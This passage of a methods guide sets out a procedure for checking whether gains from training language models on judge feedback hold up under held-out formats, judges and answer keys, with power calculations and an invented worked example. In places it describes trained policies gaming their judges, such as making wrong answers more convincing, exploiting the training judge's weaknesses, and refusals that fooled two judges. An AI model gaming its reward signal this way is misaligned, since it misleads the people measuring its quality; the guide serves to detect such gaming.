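The procedure below combines this advice with proposals that follow from the experiments on formats. No published guideline backs the proposals in the right-hand column, and nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

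| Step | Published recommendation | Proposal that goes beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the training signal | Document the judge, instructions, format and scoring (Chehbouni and colleagues) | Record the same details for the training feedback |
| 2. Choose held-out evaluations | Reflect the conditions of use (NAAIMES) | Change the format, then the judge, then add an outcome check |
| 3. Measure disagreement and noise | Repeat every setup unchanged (Yorke) | Do this for each format on base-model answers |
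| 4. Judge blind and in both orders | Randomise the order and collect both ratings and comparisons (Yagubyan) | Judge the base and trained policies in every format |
| 5. Report wins, ties and losses | Explain how the score is computed (Chehbouni and colleagues) | Show the result under more than one rule for ties |
| 6. Compute gains and intervals | Analyse differences prompt by prompt (Miller) | Do the same for retention and the match effect |
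| 7. Read answers | Read transcripts, especially odd ones (NAAIMES) | Sample prompts on which the formats conflict |
| 8. Replace used formats | Keep tuning data and final data apart (NAAIMES) | Apply the same rule to formats |

### Planning the evaluation (steps 1 and 2)

The record of the training signal should name the feedback format, the judge and its version, the exact instructions, the criteria and the source of the prompts. The exact wording matters because Yagubyan found that two sets of instructions with the same meaning produced different majority choices in 5 of 20 cases. If the reward model came from another team, the record should describe the feedback behind it. If that feedback is unknown, nobody can be sure that any format is held out. The record should also list every evaluation that anyone used to pick a reward model, a training setting or a checkpoint (a version of the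 policy saved during training).

The easiest held-out evaluation keeps the same judge and changes only the format, a combination in the four-cell scheme that most studies don't test. The next step is to add a new judge, ideally in both formats, so that a drop caused by the judge can be distinguished from one caused by the format. An outcome check, such as correctness, comes last because it measures something different from approval.

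Ratings are the natural held-out format for a policy trained on comparisons. Tripathi and colleagues recommend them for judging correctness and instruction-following, and warn that comparisons exaggerate small differences. But ratings can miss small differences that are real, so unchanged ratings alone don't show that a gain was false. A policy trained on rubrics needs to be evaluated with comparisons made without the rubric.

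Each comparison should show the judge only two answers, even when three systems are being tested. Tripathi and colleagues showed three answers to Llama-3-70B, acting as the judge, and then replaced one. The model reversed its preference between the other two in 7.1% of cases when the replaced answer came last and 13.5% when it came first.

If the prompts have no answer key, a judge can mark answers correct or incorrect, and the team can adjust for its mistakes. Suppose the judge accepts a share a of correct answers and rejects a share b of wrong ones. If a share θ of all answers is correct, the share it accepts is p = θa + (1 − θ)(1 − b), so

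θ = (p + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

People have to estimate a and b by checking a sample of answers themselves. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides confidence intervals for corrected estimates and a method for choosing the sample.

The sample must include answers from both the base model and the trained policy. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of the base model's correct answers and rejects 80% of its wrong ones. It accepts 55% of the base model's answers overall and 62% of the trained policy's. If the error rates are the same for both, the formula gives 50% correct for the base model and 60% for the trained policy, a gain of 10 points. But if training has made wrong answers more convincing, so that the judge now rejects only 66% of them, the trained policy is also 50% correct and there is no gain. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against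 using one set of error rates for different models by default.

### Measuring noise before training (step 3)

The team samples two base-model answers to each of about 300 prompts and has the judge assess every pair twice in each format. The team then calculates how often the judge's verdicts differ between formats and between reruns, and subtracts the second rate from the first to get the excess. With 300 pairs, each rate has a standard error of at most 2.9 percentage points. Every format needs its own rerun because the rerun rate can vary widely. Across Yorke's eight sets of instructions, outcomes changed between identical runs on 2.0% to 21.2% of prompts.

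The team can use the same data for a null test by treating one set of base-model answers as the trained policy's. The win rate should then be close to 50% in both formats. With 30% ties, a win rate outside roughly 45% to 55% suggests a fault, perhaps in the code that swaps the order of answers.

A high disagreement rate alone doesn't justify dropping a judge, because it also matters which pairs the judge gets wrong. Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with people on 60% of pairs, and those that made their errors on texts that clearly differed in quality were much worse at recovering the ranking. It is therefore worth adding some pairs with an obvious winner to check for such errors.

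The team also has to choose the judge's temperature. Setting it to zero cut the share of comparisons that differed from the majority verdict from 13.3% to 2.8% for one of Yagubyan's judges and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. This makes a judge more repeatable, but not more accurate. A judge that would pick answer A 60% of the time at normal temperature may now pick it every time. For a win rate with one verdict per prompt, temperature zero doesn't improve precision, because the variance of a win-or-loss score depends only on its average. If the team plans to average several verdicts per pair, the normal temperature preserves more information. The policies should run at the temperature users will get, since Miller advises against changing it just to reduce noise.

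### Collecting and counting judgements (steps 4 and 5)

An evaluation can compare the trained policy directly with the base model, or compare each of them with a fixed opponent. Suppose the base model and the opponent are equally good and the trained policy beats either of them on 60% of prompts. Both designs then show a 10-point gain, but the variance per prompt is 0.24 for the direct comparison and 0.49 for the difference between two independent win rates. The direct design therefore needs about half as many prompts and a quarter as many comparisons. A fixed opponent is more convenient for evaluating a series of checkpoints because it puts them all on one scale.

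Judges should not know which system wrote an answer, and each pair of answers should be shown in both orders. The instructions should ask for reasoning in both formats or in neither. Human judges should each work in both formats, on different prompts, or be randomly assigned to one format, so that differences between judges aren't mistaken for an effect of format.

Publishing the number of wins, ties and losses lets readers apply their own rule. For example, they can check the win share among decided prompts to see whether ties alone caused a gain to shrink. The rule for combining the two orders also affects the results. Yorke's main analysis counted a tie in one order and a slight preference in the other as a win. Treating such cases as ties lowered the disagreement between reruns from 21.2% to 19.3%.

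Ratings usually need finer values before they can be compared fairly with choices. Yagubyan estimates that a single rating on a ten-point scale has a margin of error of 1.2 points, so averaging four independent ratings would halve it. Once ratings are fine enough, the team can choose a tolerance, and two ratings that differ by less than this count as a tie. Wang and colleagues recommend a small positive tolerance for TrustJudge. The team can reasonably set it so that ratings tie about as often as comparisons do on base-model answers, then keep it fixed. The report should also give the average difference in ratings.

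### Gains and their intervals (step 6)

To get an interval for a gain, retention or the match effect, the team draws prompts at random with replacement until it has as many as in the original set, recalculates everything, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. All the judgements for a prompt must stay together in each draw, as they did in Yorke's analysis.

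Related prompts, such as translations of one question or turns in one conversation, should also stay together. On a reading benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

These intervals account for random variation in the choice of prompts, but not for variation from training or from the choice of judge and wording. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* would describe them as estimating performance on a wider population of similar questions, not just on the fixed benchmark. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that variation from judge and wording does not shrink as the number of questions grows. This variation can be as large as a match effect. When Yorke shortened the judge's instructions and removed the reasoning,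 the score fell by 4.1 points, even though the format was still a comparison. Using two wordings in each format and at least two training runs per policy would reveal some of the variation that the intervals miss.

A claim that a gain "survives" needs a threshold set in advance. If the threshold is half the matched gain, the lower end of the retention interval has to be above 50%. If the interval for a held-out gain includes zero, that doesn't necessarily mean the gain disappeared, since the test may have been too small. Teams that test many formats and subsets should also correct for the number of tests. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, can do this.

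### How many prompts to use

Power is the chance of getting a statistically significant result when an effect of a given size exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, Miller's formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ² ≈ 7.85 × v / δ²

where δ is the effect to detect and v the variance of the relevant difference on a single prompt. A match effect combines four win rates. If none of them includes ties and all are near 50%, each has a variance of 0.25. If they are also independent, v = 1, and detecting a match effect of 5 points (2.5 per policy) takes 7.85 / 0.05² ≈ 3,140 prompts.

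Real evaluations usually need fewer. With a share t of ties, the variance of a win rate near 50% falls to 0.25 × (1 − t). Correlation between the policies' scores on the same prompts lowers the variance further, as does correlation between one policy's leads in the two formats. Each row below adds one assumption to the row above:

| Assumption | Variance v | Prompts for a 5-point match effect |
|---|---|---|
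| Independent win rates, no ties | 1.00 | 3,140 |
| 35% ties in each format | 0.65 | 2,040 |
| The policies' scores correlate at 0.3 | 0.46 | 1,430 |
| One policy's leads in the two formats correlate at 0.3 | 0.32 | 1,000 |

Ties reduce the number of prompts needed if the effect is still 5 points after counting them, but they also shrink the effect. A match effect of 5 points among decided prompts becomes 3.25 points with 35% ties, and detecting that with independent win rates takes about 4,830 prompts, more than with no ties.

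With 553 prompts, the human evaluation by Bansal and colleagues has 80% power to detect a match effect of about 12 points under the assumptions in the first row, or 6.7 points under those in the last row. The smaller figure is just above the effect they estimated.

When new prompts are cheap, they are a better use of money than repeated judgements. Let V be the variance between prompts, s² the variance between repeated judgements of the same prompt, and K the number of judgements per prompt. With a budget of B judgements, the variance of the average score is

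(V + s²/K) / (B/K) = (KV + s²) / B

which is smallest at K = 1. Yagubyan's advice to run 10 to 50 trials per question makes sense for deciding individual questions, but would waste most of the budget for a win rate. (Judging both orders is still worthwhile, because it removes a bias and not just noise.) If the number of prompts is fixed, repeats do help. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

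Adding a second judge is probably more informative than rerunning the first many times. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) checked 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating an older one. Twelve held in every rerun of the main judge, but only eight held with every judge.

### Reading answers and replacing formats (steps 7 and 8)

Someone should read at least 60 of the trained policy's answers next to the base model's. About half should come from prompts where the trained policy wins in the matched format and loses in the held-out one, because these are most likely to show what the formats reward differently. The rest should come from prompts where it wins in both. Without them, the reader could miss a trick that works in every format, like the refusals that fooled two judges in the experiments at Meta and Yale.

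Readers should not know which group a prompt belongs to. They can note length, tone, unsupported claims and requirements the user never set, then compare how often each appears in the two groups. If a fault does not appear in a random sample of 60 answers, its true rate is probably below 5%.

A held-out format stops being held-out once its results influence a choice, as with private testing on Chatbot Arena. Retesting the winner on new prompts removes the luck from its score, but repeated selection still tends to favour whatever the format rewards. NAAIMES recommends separate sets of questions for exploring, tuning and final evaluation. The equivalent for formats is to use one freely during development and keep another unused until the policy is final. A format that has already influenced a choice could be replaced with a rubric by new writers, ratings collected after users learn the outcome,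 or a test with an answer key.

### From raw counts to a verdict

The following numbers are invented. A team trains one policy on comparisons and another on ratings. The same judge then assesses both policies and the base model against a fixed opponent on 1,000 new prompts:

| Format | System | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Base model | 380 | 140 | 480 | 45 | |
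| Comparison | Comparison-trained | 550 | 120 | 330 | 61 | 16 |
| Comparison | Rating-trained | 470 | 140 | 390 | 54 | 9 |
| Rating | Base model | 270 | 380 | 350 | 46 | |
| Rating | Comparison-trained | 340 | 360 | 300 | 52 | 6 |
| Rating | Rating-trained | 370 | 360 | 270 | 55 | 9 |

The comparison-trained policy leads by 7 points when the two are evaluated by comparison, and the rating-trained policy leads by 3 when they are evaluated by rating. Adding the two leads gives a match effect of 10 points, or 5 per policy.

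A real team would now compute confidence intervals by resampling its prompts. This example instead assumes that different systems' scores on the same prompt correlate at 0.3, and that gains and leads correlate at 0.3 across formats. The 95% interval is then about 6 to 14 points for the match effect, 3.6 to 10.4 for the 7-point lead, and 0.1 to 5.9 for the 3-point lead. Both leads' intervals exclude zero, so the crossover holds up, though only barely for the 3-point lead. The comparison-trained policy retains 6/16 = 38% of its gain, with an interval of roughly 20% to 55%.

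Ties explain part of the drop. Among decided prompts, the comparison-trained policy gains 18.3 points by comparison and 9.6 by rating, so it keeps 52% of its gain, up from 38% across all prompts. Ties don't explain the crossover, since each policy still leads in its own format, by 7.8 and 4.7 points. Uniform shrinkage doesn't explain it either. Together the policies gained 25 points by comparison and 15 by rating, a ratio of 0.6. If every gain shrank by that ratio under rating, the match effect would be 2.8 points, not 10.

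The team also tests 400 questions with an answer key. The base model gets 248 right, the comparison-trained policy 244 and the rating-trained policy 256, and none of these differences is distinguishable from chance. When the team reads the answers, the comparison-trained policy's seem more confident, especially where the two formats conflict.

The comparison-trained policy appears to have improved in both formats, but its 16-point gain seems to depend heavily on the judge seeing another answer, and there is no evidence of greater knowledge. The team can't claim that most of the gain carries over, because the retention interval extends far below 50%. If users will see one answer at a time, the rating-trained policy is the slightly better choice.

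### What to test next

| Result | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Both policies' gains shrink by the same proportion | Ties, coarse ratings | Use finer ratings and compare decided prompts |
| Each policy leads in its own format | Match effect | Rewrite answers to remove one suspected quality, such as a confident tone, and judge them again in both formats |
| One policy leads in both formats | Better training overall, perhaps with a smaller match effect | Calculate the match effect from all four results |
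| With the same judge, the matched gain becomes a held-out loss | A trade-off, such as completeness for brevity | Read the conflicting answers and test earlier checkpoints |
| The gain holds in a new format but not with a new judge | Exploited weaknesses of the training judge | Add people or a judge from another model family |
| The gain holds everywhere except on the answer key | Better style, or more convincing mistakes | Give judges more time and the relevant facts |
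| Formats disagree hardly more often than reruns do | Noise on closely matched answers | Add prompts and check pairs with a clear winner |
| The held-out gain is larger than the matched one | A more sensitive format, or a noisy matched gain | Test a second policy in both formats |

These causes can occur together. For example, a policy may both exploit its training judge and benefit from coarse ratings. Each later test should therefore still change only one thing.

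### When retention misleads and when a matched format is right

Retention is unreliable when the matched gain is small. If a policy gains 2 points in the matched format and 1.5 in the held-out one, each with a standard error of 1.5, its retention is 75%, but the data are compatible with almost any value. When the matched gain is less than about two standard errors from zero, a 95% interval for the ratio is unbounded. A sensible rule is to report retention only if the matched gain is at least three standard errors from zero, and otherwise to report the two gains and their difference. The ratio also makes no sense when both gains are negative, since a loss of 4 points in the matched format and 2 in the held-out one would count as 50% retention. Win rates near 100% also distort the ratio.

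Sometimes the matched format is the right one to trust. If a writing tool shows two drafts and the user picks one, comparisons are close to how people will use it. If a document must contain certain items by law, a rubric may be the real standard. In these cases, a held-out format mainly checks for side effects. NAAIMES advises that evaluations reflect the conditions of use as far as practical. A comparison is harder to defend as the main test of an ordinary chat assistant, because its users usually see one answer. Even where the format matches real use, the judges should resemble the users and know what the users will eventually know.

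### A reporting template

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Training signal | Format, judge and version, instructions, criteria, source of prompts |
| Selection | Every evaluation that influenced the choice of reward model, settings or checkpoint |
| Evaluations | For each one: format, matched or held-out, judge, instructions, temperature, handling of answer order |
| Noise | Disagreement between formats and between reruns of each format; result of the null test |
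| Counts | Wins, ties and losses for the base model and each policy in every format |
| Effects | Gains with 95% intervals; match effect if there are two policies; retention if the matched gain is large enough |
| Limits of the intervals | Whether they cover prompts only, or also judges, wordings and training runs |
| Outcome check | What it measured, and how people verified the judge's accuracy on each model's answers |
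| Answers read | Number, method of sampling, faults found |
| Changes of plan | Anything the team decided after seeing results |

### A version for small budgets

A team with one policy and little money can use 300 new prompts and one judge. The judge compares the trained policy's answer to each prompt with the base model's, in both orders (600 comparisons), and rates each answer once (600 ratings). Repeating both formats on 100 of the prompts adds 400 judgements, bringing the total to 1,600. Someone then reads 30 pairs of answers, mostly those where the two formats give conflicting results.

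If 20% of comparisons and 40% of ratings are ties, this design has 80% power to detect a win rate that differs from 50% by about 7 points in comparisons or 6 points in ratings. That is enough to detect a large reversal, such as the one in medical answers when judges worked without the rubric, but not to estimate a match effect. Any remaining money should go to a second judge from another model family before more reruns.
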